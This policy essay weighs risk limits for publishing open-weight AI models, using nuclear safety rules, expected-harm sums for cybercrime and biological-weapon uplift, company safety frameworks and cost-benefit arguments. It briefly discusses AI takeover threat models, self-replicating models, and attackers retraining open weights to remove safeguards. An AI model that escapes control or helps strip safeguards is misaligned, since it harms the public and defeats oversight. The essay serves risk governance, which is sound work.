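British limits on individual risk protect the few people who live near a reactor, but an AI model could endanger everyone at once. If an attack that would kill 60 million of the world's eight billion people had a 1% chance of happening each year, each person's yearly risk of dying in it would be about 1 in 13,000, which is below the British upper boundary of 1 in 10,000. Yet the expected toll would be 600,000 deaths a year. Limits on individual risk can't deal with such dangers, so regulators also set "societal" limits on accidents that kill many people.

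The Dutch nuclear rule is a strict example. Koessler and colleagues, citing a 2020 guide by the Dutch regulator, ANVS, report that the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people must not exceed 10⁻⁵/N². For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and N² is 10,000, so the limit is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion a year. Dividing by N instead would make the limit a hundred times more lenient, at 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million.

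| Deaths | Limit if divided by N² | Expected deaths a year at that limit | Limit if divided by N | Expected deaths a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 0.0000001 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 |

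Dividing by N keeps the expected number of deaths the same for accidents of every size, at one death in 10,000 years. Someone who counts each death equally would choose this rule. Under the Dutch rule, an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times less likely, so the expected number of deaths it permits falls as accidents get larger.

Britain is more lenient. ONR puts the upper boundary for accidents that kill 100 or more people at 1 in 100,000 a year and the lower boundary at 1 in 10 million. The Dutch limit for 100 deaths equals the lower British boundary. The British figures don't become stricter as the number of deaths rises, although a separate principle in the draft expects designers to make large releases of radioactive material physically impossible or extremely unlikely.

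Being this averse to large accidents is easiest to defend for the largest catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. A disaster of that size can fill every hospital and stop food deliveries, and it may leave nobody unaffected to send help. A thousand separate accidents with the same total toll would do none of this. But a death is no worse for the victim because 999 other people die on the same day, and if a regulator spends heavily to prevent one rare disaster when the same money would prevent more deaths in small accidents, more people die overall.

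The Dutch rule is also hardest to use in those cases. For a million deaths, N is 100,000 and the limit is 10⁻¹⁵, or a one-in-a-quadrillion chance per year. No analyst could show that a model with advanced knowledge of virology met that standard. The rule would effectively ban publishing such models, and a regulator that didn't intend a ban would have to make the limit fall less steeply for the largest death tolls.

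### Where benefits come in

Refusing to release a model "however useful it is" is mostly compatible with weighing benefits against harms, because the weighing can be done when the limit is chosen rather than each time it is applied. Parliament weighs shorter journeys against deaths when it sets a speed limit, but a driver can't escape a fine by proving that the trip was valuable. Koessler and colleagues make the same distinction for risk thresholds. Guidance often tells regulators to ignore benefits above the unacceptable level, and they read this as advice about using a threshold. Whoever defines the threshold should always consider benefits.

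One nuclear reactor at Hinkley Point C in south-west England, for example, could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. According to the UK government's review, a regulator ruling on a particular plant may not count this benefit, but ministers should weigh it when they set the level of nuclear risk the country will tolerate.

For AI, a government might set a somewhat higher limit on risk because it expects open-weight models to improve medicine and education. A developer whose model exceeded that limit couldn't then justify releasing it by arguing that millions of people wanted to use it.

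Under this arrangement, the government judges the benefits instead of the company that stands to profit, and every developer follows the same rule. But the government must judge a whole class of models before most of them exist, so even a well-chosen limit will sometimes block a release that would have done more good than harm. Supporters of a limit and people who would weigh each release separately disagree mainly about whether a rule that holds under pressure is worth those losses. The government can reduce the losses by revising the limit for everyone at set intervals, but the limit will have no effect if it rises whenever an attractive model exceeds it.

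The reconciliation won't satisfy people who want a limit because they believe that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on others without their consent. They will object to trading that risk for benefits at any stage. Some regulators partly accommodate such concerns. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

### When the estimates are unreliable

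All these limits assume that someone can estimate the risk. A nuclear operator can analyse how pumps and valves fail, but people who misuse an AI model choose their targets and change their plans. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, so analysts rely on risk models and expert opinion. The evidence is also scattered, since companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds no stable scientific consensus on the subject, because the technology changes so fast.

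A precise limit may be useless without a good estimate of the risk. If estimates run from 1 in a million to 1 in 50 a year, a developer can't use a limit of 1 in 10,000 to decide whether to release a model. The limit may even make estimates worse by giving companies a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work to counter this. One assessor could estimate how much a model helps an attacker acquire a pathogen and another how much it helps the attacker release one, so that neither assessor controls the final figure.

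Their main answer is to use the limit indirectly. A regulator or company would decide how much risk is acceptable, trace how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. Testers can check whether a model has reached it far more reliably than they can measure the risk.

British radiation rules contain a similar conversion. The regulator starts from a broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year and assumes that each sievert, a unit of radiation dose, raises the chance of a fatal cancer by 5 percentage points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a target of 0.00002 sieverts (0.02 millisieverts) a year for people living outside a nuclear site. An operator can then compare doses with the target instead of counting cancers.

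The same example shows how an uncertain assumption may make a limit too strict. People in Britain receive about 2.7 millisieverts a year on average, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, so the target is about 135 times smaller than that. The UK government's review calls the target overly conservative, partly because scientists are unsure whether the 5% assumption holds at such low doses. Likewise, a capability threshold based on a guess about how many people want to build biological weapons could block harmless models if the guess is too high, or let dangerous ones through if it is too low. Koessler and colleagues think companies already tend to err on the strict side, because they mostly ask whether a capability could lead to disaster and seldom how likely that is.

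Capability thresholds therefore move the uncertainty to an earlier stage, though they don't remove it. At that stage, outsiders have time to examine the assumptions and no company is waiting to launch a finished product. This is a substantial improvement, and it answers the claim that limits are useless until risk estimates become precise. Nuclear inspectors don't wait for precise estimates either, because ONR lets them focus on the hazard itself where it is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. A capability threshold is similarly based on what a model can do.

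For now, Koessler and colleagues would still use limits only to inform decisions. A company that exceeded one might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. The proposal would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lenient, if it doubted those estimates or if the capability brought substantial benefits. This flexibility is defensible for a hosted model, which the company can withdraw, but for open weights it brings back the case-by-case appeal to benefits that a limit is supposed to exclude.

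Their advice about margins of safety suits open weights better. They recommend a wider margin when the possible harm is more serious and harder to reverse. By that reasoning, an open-weight model needs a wider margin than the same model behind an API.

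## Turning a limit into a test for an open-weight model

No one has measured how much wider that margin should be, but Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, assume that attackers could do twice as much harm with a published model as with the same model behind public hosted access. They use this assumption in a calculation that starts with a limit on harm and ends with a decision about how to release a model. They wanted a common scale because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI word their capability thresholds so differently that outsiders struggle to compare them.

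### The expected-harm calculation

For each kind of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities:

*Expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success*

They do this for a world with the AI model and for a baseline without AI, and the difference is the harm the model adds. They then add up the differences for all kinds of attack and multiply the total by an exposure factor for how freely attackers can use the model. Hosted access open to any customer has a factor of 1.

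Their worked example is cybercrime. They start from an estimated cost of $500 billion a year without AI and divide it among ten kinds of attack, from phishing by unskilled criminals to sabotage by states. Then they ask how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add.

For phishing, they start from a baseline of 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed, each causing $10,000 in harm. They assume that the model would add 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these would succeed. That makes 1.92 million extra successes and $19.2 billion in extra harm. For ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, they assume 5,000 extra attempts and $4 million in harm per success. They assume that 60% of these attempts would succeed because Mythos Preview completed a 32-step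 attack on a simulated company network in six of ten trials. That makes $12 billion in extra harm.

The ten kinds total $67.9 billion a year. The limit used here is $1 billion, from California's definition of a catastrophic risk. That is about 1.5% of the total, so a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public hosted access.

Anterola and colleagues calculate exposure by multiplying four factors that a host can reduce: how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work, and how often the host fails to notice them. They then add an allowance for leaks. In an invented example, vetting keeps out 90% of attackers, usage limits halve what the rest can do, and monitoring misses one abuser in five. Exposure falls to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1% of the public level, and a 0.5% allowance for leaks raises the total to the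 1.5% target.

A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this, and Anterola and colleagues give open weights an exposure factor of 2, which raises the added harm to $135.8 billion a year. To meet the limit, the developer would need a less dangerous model that would add no more than $500 million a year in harm through public hosted access.

| Form of release | Exposure factor | Added harm a year | If cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
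|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public hosted access | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Hosted access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Hosted access for vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Near 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

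On these figures, open weights add twice as much harm as ordinary public access but more than 400 times as much as access for vetted customers. A developer that would otherwise host its model for everyone therefore adds much less harm by releasing the weights than one that would otherwise serve only vetted customers.

### How far to trust the figures

Nearly all the inputs are assumptions that Anterola and colleagues chose to illustrate the method, and they warn against basing release decisions on them without independent checks. The exposure factor of 2 has no source, and using it for every kind of attacker is probably too simple, since a state can run a very large model on its own hardware and a petty criminal usually can't. The 60% success rate comes from a simulation, and a real company may be harder to break into. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied the estimated chances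 of success at each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4%, which would cut the added harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

The calculation also omits two effects that work in opposite directions. It counts only extra attempts, not any help the model gives to existing criminals. If the 80 million existing phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, they would add another $16 billion. Anterola and colleagues leave out AI's help to defenders too, but they calculate that if better defences prevented half the added harm from the less skilled kinds of attack, the total for public hosted access would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion.

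None of these corrections would bring the total for a published model of this ability under $1 billion. But California's limit applies to damage from a single incident, so it isn't directly comparable to the total, which covers a whole year and consists mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough point of reference.

Only two of the ten kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion per success: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and a national-scale compromise, at $10 billion. On the same assumptions, open weights would add about 0.005 such attacks a year, or roughly one every 190 years. A limit on the yearly total is largely a limit on fraud, so someone who mainly fears catastrophes should put the limit on the probability of these two kinds of attack instead.

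The total also differs little between dangerous models and weaker ones. A model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year through public hosted access. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all ten trials of the attack, yet a $1 billion limit would have prevented Anthropic from offering it to the public in February 2026.

Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed capability threshold on the simulated attack rather than on the dollar figures. A model would cross the threshold once testers could show that it sometimes completes the entire attack. No model had completed it before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten trials, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so testers would have to decide beforehand how many trials to run.

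They would also have to set how much computing the model may use, because success rates keep rising as it uses more. Anterola and colleagues propose 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. That may be too few for open weights, since an attacker with a private copy can use as many tokens as he can pay for.

Crossing the threshold would trigger stronger safeguards, but Anterola and colleagues say it should not by itself decide whether a model is released. A model's host could respond by vetting customers and monitoring them more closely, but for open weights, crossing the same threshold would come close to ruling out release.

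### Why there is no figure for biological weapons

When Anterola and colleagues applied the method to biology, they found too little evidence to support a number. For cybercrime, analysts can check their assumptions against breach reports and insurance claims. Experts can estimate how many people attempt a sophisticated biological attack, how often they succeed and how many people die, but such attacks have been too rare for them to check their estimates against real cases.

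Tests of AI models measure only part of what determines whether an attack would succeed. An attacker has to complete several stages, including planning, obtaining materials, preparing the weapon and delivering it, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of completing everything afterwards. A model that made the planning flawless would raise the overall chance only from 0.5% to 1%. Most tests measure knowledge that helps with planning, and the best models already score near the maximum on them. Very few tests measure the practical stages that stop most people.

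This is less reassuring than it sounds, because some stages can be completed in several ways, and a person who fails with one method may succeed with another. Laboratory automation and specialised biological software are also making practical work easier. Anterola and colleagues describe the practical barriers as real but eroding.

They do outline what a future threshold might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and analysts would run many simulations to reflect the uncertainty. A model might cross the threshold if at least a tenth of the simulations showed it doubling an attacker's chance of success, with the gains coming at the practical stages. Anthropic's own trials used a similar doubling as the warning level. Participants' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, while the later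 Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, and the differences between models may be chance.

The method is therefore furthest from producing a number in the cases where a mistake would be worst. Until someone collects the missing estimates, a decision about a model with advanced biological abilities has to rely on judgement.

### Danger set against resilience

Tse and colleagues build their framework on judgement from the start. They consider three sources of danger together:

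- The deployment environment is where people run the model and under what rules and supervision.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, from a terrorist to a careless engineer.
- The enabling capability is what the model can do once nothing restrains it.

They weigh these three dangers against societal resilience, a society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from harm done with AI. A model crosses the risk threshold when the combined dangers exceed that capacity.

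The factors resemble those in the expected-harm calculation. The environment and the threat source affect the number of attempts and the exposure, capability affects the chance of success, and resilience affects both that chance and the damage. But Tse and colleagues recommend one overall judgement rather than multiplying the factors, and they take their specific danger lines from a companion framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

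Including resilience means the same model can be too dangerous in one year and acceptable in another. A model that finds flaws in hospital software may become tolerable once hospitals install repairs in days instead of months. But it is unclear whose resilience should count. Published weights reach every country at once, including those with the weakest defences, and an engineered disease released in one country could spread to the rest. A developer should probably judge pandemic risk by the resilience of the least prepared countries instead of its own.

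The overall judgement places a model in one of three zones, whose labels echo the British nuclear regulator's.

| Zone | Judgement | Decision about open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have modified maliciously | Publish, with documentation and monitoring of reported problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further protections | Restrict access or widen it in stages, for example by hosting the model while assessing publication |
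| Red | Risk is unacceptable | Suspend release until a new assessment |

The green zone has the most demanding condition, since a developer can't qualify just by showing that its model refuses dangerous requests. The usual protections for the yellow zone, such as identity checks and request filters, only work if the developer hosts the model, so a yellow rating usually means not publishing the weights yet. Z.AI followed this pattern in August 2026, when it let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only warn others and help them prepare.

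The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* similarly proposes tiers of release based on demonstrated safety and context. Tiers avoid a crude choice between publishing everything and nothing. But they constrain a developer only if an outsider can check which tier a model belongs in, and a holistic judgement is hard to check. Z.AI helped write the framework and would apply it to its own products.

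### Why open weights get lower capability limits

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, partly because attackers can make it more capable than it was when testers measured it before release. Suppose testers score models from 0 to 100 on some dangerous skill, and the danger becomes unacceptable at 60. If a skilled team could raise a published model's score by 15 points through further training, the developer would have to refuse to publish a model that scored 45. A host that allows no retraining could offer a model that scored closer to 60, and its filters might let it offer one that scored even higher.

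A published model also becomes available to every kind of attacker at once. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of an AI developer. Because altered copies spread, the limit has to account for any version the most capable group could make, which ordinary users could then download.

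Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the limits might rise over time if users of open models find and fix dangers together. A developer should wait for evidence of this before relying on it.

### A margin below expert ability

Tse and colleagues advise developers to weigh the added risk of openness against the added benefit. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reject this approach for the gravest dangers. They call intolerable risks "absolute" and see no benefit that could justify them. They would let regulators balance benefits against risks only below that level. Koessler and colleagues are less strict and would count benefits when choosing the limit itself.

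For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Raman and colleagues propose that a model exceeds the limit if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. They would set a firm limit earlier for these weapons than for cyberattacks because, like Amodei, they expect physical defences to take longer. They would also set some limits without regard to a model's safeguards, since attackers can often get around them.

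Anthropic had defined its danger threshold by the ability of human experts. Raman and colleagues also suggest a margin that would keep open-weight models well below that threshold, perhaps halfway to it.

The meaning of "halfway" depends on the scale. Anterola and colleagues report that human experts score about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work. Halfway would therefore be 11%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had already scored about 30% in 2024. On this scale, the rule would have barred open release of any model as knowledgeable as GPT-4o, although RAND researchers reported that year that the language models they tested gave no statistically significant help in planning a biological attack.

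The same rule could be very lenient if it were applied to uplift. If experts completed a task 40% of the time and novices 4%, the halfway point would be 22%, so a model could be released even if it made novices more than five times as likely to succeed. A margin is only useful if whoever sets it also specifies the measurement and shows how it relates to danger.

Raman and colleagues are more helpful on uncertain results. With a limit of 10 percentage points of uplift, an experiment might find 7 points, with a plausible range of 2 to 12. The model passes if testers look only at the average and fails if they require the whole range to be under the limit. Raman and colleagues mention both rules and say that testers should run a larger experiment when the range overlaps the limit. The stricter rule makes more sense for open weights because no one can recall them.

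Much of the same team argued that this was already a practical matter in June 2025. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) said that new models had begun to approach the thresholds companies had set, so some releases would have to be refused.

### What companies' own rules forbid

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes companies' safety policies as nested "if-then" commitments. Crossing a lower threshold might limit access to verified users, and crossing a higher one might rule out public release.

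Meta has one of the more detailed policies among companies that have published weights. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, divides models into three levels of catastrophic risk. A model is high-risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to a scenario such as a small group making a known biological weapon. It is critical if, for example, deploying it would uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. Meta will deploy a high-risk model only after showing that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

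Another rule makes this much harder to satisfy for open weights. When Meta tests safeguards, it assumes that an attacker can only send requests to a hosted model but can also retrain an open-weight one. Together, the two rules bar Meta from publishing the weights of a high-risk model unless its safeguards survive retraining, even though Meta could host the same model with safeguards that don't. Meta says the framework's standards apply to open, restricted and closed releases alike, so the difference comes from what the attacker is assumed to be able to do.

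Meta rates a model as no more than a moderate hacking risk if the model solves fewer than 75% of simple challenges in every category, given ten attempts at each. A model that does better needs harder tests. Meta rates it high-risk if, for example, it breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms. An outsider with the same test could check such a result.

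The figures for biological weapons are less convincing. As an illustration, Meta would require a model to respond safely to at least 80% of requests on one set of dangerous questions, and to at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around its refusals. A model could therefore meet the second standard while answering up to 60% of those requests unsafely. For open weights, neither percentage means much unless Meta measures it after retraining the model.

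Meta counts only harms that people could not cause without general-purpose AI. OpenAI's April 2025 policy, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, similarly compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. Because both baselines are pre-AI, small increases in risk can't accumulate unnoticed. OpenAI weakens that advantage by separately allowing itself to relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful.

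Other policies are less specific. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale" without giving an amount. Anthropic had no cyber threshold in April 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, although its Mythos Preview did far better on the simulated attack than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI's policy classed as high-risk. Zhang notes that Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities. That was cautious, but releasing the model would not have broken any of the company's own cyber rules.

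Such gaps are common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many policies also say that the company "may consider" an important step such as a pause, which lets it do nothing without breaking its policy. The scores measure only the written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy.

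Testers can apply the same definite threshold and reach different answers if they imagine different attackers. A model that gives little help to a lone novice might help a trained team a great deal. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing begins, including technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Medical researchers similarly register their plans before a trial so that they can't adjust the question to fit the result. Zhang considers describing the attacker in advance most urgent for open-weight developers.

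Some results will be inconclusive even when testers prepare carefully. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Meta has a sensible default for hacking. It treats a model that does well on the simple challenges as high-risk until the harder tests are finished, and doesn't deploy it in the meantime. The same default would suit open-weight models with advanced biological abilities. Supporters of openness can fairly object that even tests that find no danger can't prove a model safe, so a developer could remain in doubt forever. A workable rule would therefore have to state in advance how much testing is enough and which attackers it must cover.

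## Weigh all expected gains and losses

A fixed limit on risk can block a release that would have prevented more deaths than it caused. People who reject such limits would weigh each release separately and publish a model whenever the expected total of gains and losses was better than the total for withholding it. A large chance of disaster would usually lead them to withhold the model too, but only because it makes the expected total so bad.

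*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for "rigorous cost-benefit analysis" instead of an ideological commitment to open weights, then concludes that publishing any model able to create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Weighing gains and losses becomes controversial when a model is dangerous but the expected gains from release still exceed the expected losses.

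### An argument for publishing dangerous models

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made an argument of this kind in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt thought other companies' models had reached that level or soon would, and asked what would happen if someone published the weights of such a model.

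Greenblatt guessed that open-weight models of this ability would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody publishes them and closed models have good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires either an increase of about 0.33 points or some chance of far deadlier pandemics. Vasco Grilo calculated in a comment on the post that epidemics since 1900 imply an average of 2.36 million deaths a year in today's population. Greenblatt's figure would add about 4% to that.

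Greenblatt then valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the cost of the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset this, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model only as a hosted service. He doubted that it would, so he would count the release as harmful if he considered only the ordinary benefits.

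Greenblatt changes his answer because he fears later AI systems that could do all human intellectual work. He thinks there is about a 30% chance that such systems take control from humanity, and he expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people, averaged over all the possibilities. He thinks open weights lower this danger because they let researchers outside the AI companies do safety work that needs the weights, and because they show the public more of what AI can do, which may lead people to take the risks more seriously. He admits that open weights could also add to the danger by helping outsiders build more capable AI, but he thinks the reduction in later risk probably outweighs the deaths that open weights would cause.

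Even so, he doesn't campaign for such releases. He calls them "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a future risk, and thinks advocates can do more good elsewhere. He would also regard publication as a unilateral and aggressive act by the company unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, had decided on it. But he advises people who mainly fear a takeover not to campaign against these releases either, because that would start a draining political fight over something that probably helps their cause. He would rather press companies to keep their safety promises, to remove virology from the training data of open models, and to support stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. He thinks removing the data might cut the risk to a half or a third, and good screening could eliminate most of it at this level of ability.

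Greenblatt's argument covers only a limited range of models. He expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or can copy and sustain themselves without human help. He is also more inclined to oppose release once models can greatly speed up research on new biological weapons. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since June 2025, so anyone applying his conclusion to a current model first has to check whether it has these capabilities.

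### A very small break-even

Suppose a takeover would kill all eight billion people alive. The change in its probability that equals 100,000 deaths is then

*100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000125, or 0.00125 percentage points*

That is one chance in 80,000. A release that caused 100,000 deaths would offset them if it lowered the probability of takeover from 30% to 29.99875%. The deaths would recur every year but the reduction in probability counts only once, so offsetting ten years of deaths would take a reduction of 0.0125 percentage points. Greenblatt doesn't assume that a takeover would kill everyone. On his figure of 20%, the expected toll is 1.6 billion deaths, and a release would have to reduce that toll by one part in 16,000 to offset a year of deaths.

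A widely used open model could help safety researchers enough to lower the probability of takeover by 0.00125 points. It could just as easily raise the probability by that much, for example by showing less careful developers how to build a stronger system, and this would double the expected loss of life. No experiment could detect a change that small in either direction, so the possible benefit does not settle the case for release.

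Suppose an analyst is sure that a release will change the probability of takeover by 0.1 percentage points but isn't sure in which direction.

| Chance that the release lowers the risk | Expected fall in the probability of takeover | Expected lives saved | Balance after 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.01 points | −800,000 | −900,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −100,000 |
| 50.5% | 0.001 points | 80,000 | −20,000 |
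| 51% | 0.002 points | 160,000 | +60,000 |
| 55% | 0.01 points | 800,000 | +700,000 |

Under this rule, the release would be acceptable only at a confidence above about 50.6%, but nobody can tell a 50.5% chance from a 51% chance on a question like this.

Someone with good evidence that open weights help safety research could reasonably be 55% or 60% confident, which would make the case for release strong. The dispute is therefore about how good the evidence is. If outside researchers mostly work with small models, which are cheaper to run and less useful to terrorists, publishing the largest ones adds little to their research. Greenblatt himself says the benefits would be much lower if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

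The argument is also easy to abuse because the break-even is so small. A company could defend almost any release by claiming that it lowers the chance of extinction by a few thousandths of a percentage point, and an opponent could block it by claiming an equally small increase.

### How many people would die

The estimate of deaths is also uncertain, although its direction is clearer. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by individuals and very small groups. The model multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the shares who could make a virus, would escape detection, and would try in a given year, and then by the chance that an attack starts an epidemic and the deaths that would follow. Righetti supposes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also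 helps them plan an attack. Without further precautions, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

Greenblatt's figure is eight times as high, but the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Righetti estimates a larger increase in probability but a much smaller toll, about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. The ranges are also wide. With AI's help, the expected toll from these attacks could be anywhere from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, and higher if AI also helps people discover new viruses. Six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the work, and their median answers imply about 6,000 extra deaths. If 12,000 is right, the break-even falls to 0.00015 percentage points. That makes a release easier to justify for someone who already believes it lowers the risk of takeover,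 but it isn't evidence for that belief.

Larger surveys show how much such forecasts depend on precautions and new evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Even with that AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if governments required closed weights and DNA screening and companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards. The experts judged these measures together, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of keeping weights closed.

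Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked forecasters to estimate a similar risk before and after a laboratory trial found that AI gave novices no significant help. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to assume that a later trial found AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters gave a median of 0.7%, roughly double the original forecast. A single trial could therefore about double one of the main estimates used to weigh gains against losses.

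### Similar factors, a different conclusion

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) also weighed benefits against risks in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, without quantifying either. They concluded that open release had done substantial net good for most software and AI so far, but that some highly capable models would soon be too risky to publish, "at least initially". These models might become safe to publish later, as safety methods and societal resilience improved.

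Seger and colleagues disagree with Greenblatt in large part because of how they count benefits. For each benefit of openness, they ask how much of it people could get in a less dangerous way, such as structured access for researchers, and credit open release only with the remainder. They agree that outsiders with the weights can help find complex safety problems, which is close to the benefit Greenblatt relies on, but they think selected auditors and researchers could do much of that work without open release. They also don't weigh a possible reduction in takeover risk against the deaths from misuse. Without that reduction, Greenblatt would reach their conclusion for models that help amateurs make biological weapons.

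A formal model doesn't remove this dependence on judgement. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, scores each way of releasing a model as follows:

*Welfare = discounted total of (benefits − harm) over time − one-off loss from irreversibility*

The one-off loss covers harm that persists because nobody can recall the weights. With one set of illustrative inputs, the best policy gives chosen defenders the model about 1.7 years before publication. It scores −1.07, compared with −1.11 for immediate publication with safeguards, −1.46 for controlled hosted access and −1.96 for publication with few restrictions. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, and each of the four policies scored best in some of them. Immediate publication with safeguards did so most often, in 44% of cases, and controlled access did so in 18%. But the share for controlled access fell to 8% when Commey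 narrowed the ranges of the inputs and rose to 32% when he widened them, so these shares are weak evidence of which policy is best.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models release as a game between an attacker and a defender. It favours a head start for defenders far more clearly, because it makes more confident assumptions. A head start does better than immediate public release in 80% to 95% of its simulated cases.

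The choice of discount rate can remove Greenblatt's main consideration. Commey's illustrative rate is 35% a year, which means multiplying a harm *t* years away by e^(−0.35*t*). A catastrophe ten years from now then counts for 3% as much as the same catastrophe today, unless the analyst enters it separately as a one-off loss. Someone who gives future deaths the same weight as present ones would reject that rate, and could rank the policies differently even if they agreed on all the facts.

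### The value of waiting

A positive total doesn't justify publishing today if publishing later would be better. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this problem for the development of natural land. A government that leaves an ancient forest standing this year can clear it next year, but it can't restore the forest after clearing it. If it might learn more about the forest's worth in the meantime, keeping the choice open has value, which economists call quasi-option value.

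Consider a model with invented values. Publishing it brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 90 if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is 8%. Publishing now is worth

*0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90 = +2.0*

Now suppose the developer can wait until tests show for certain whether the model is safe, and that the delay costs 2 of the 10 units of benefit. The developer publishes a safe model for a gain of 8 and withholds a dangerous one for a gain of nothing:

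*0.92 × 8 + 0.08 × 0 = +7.36*

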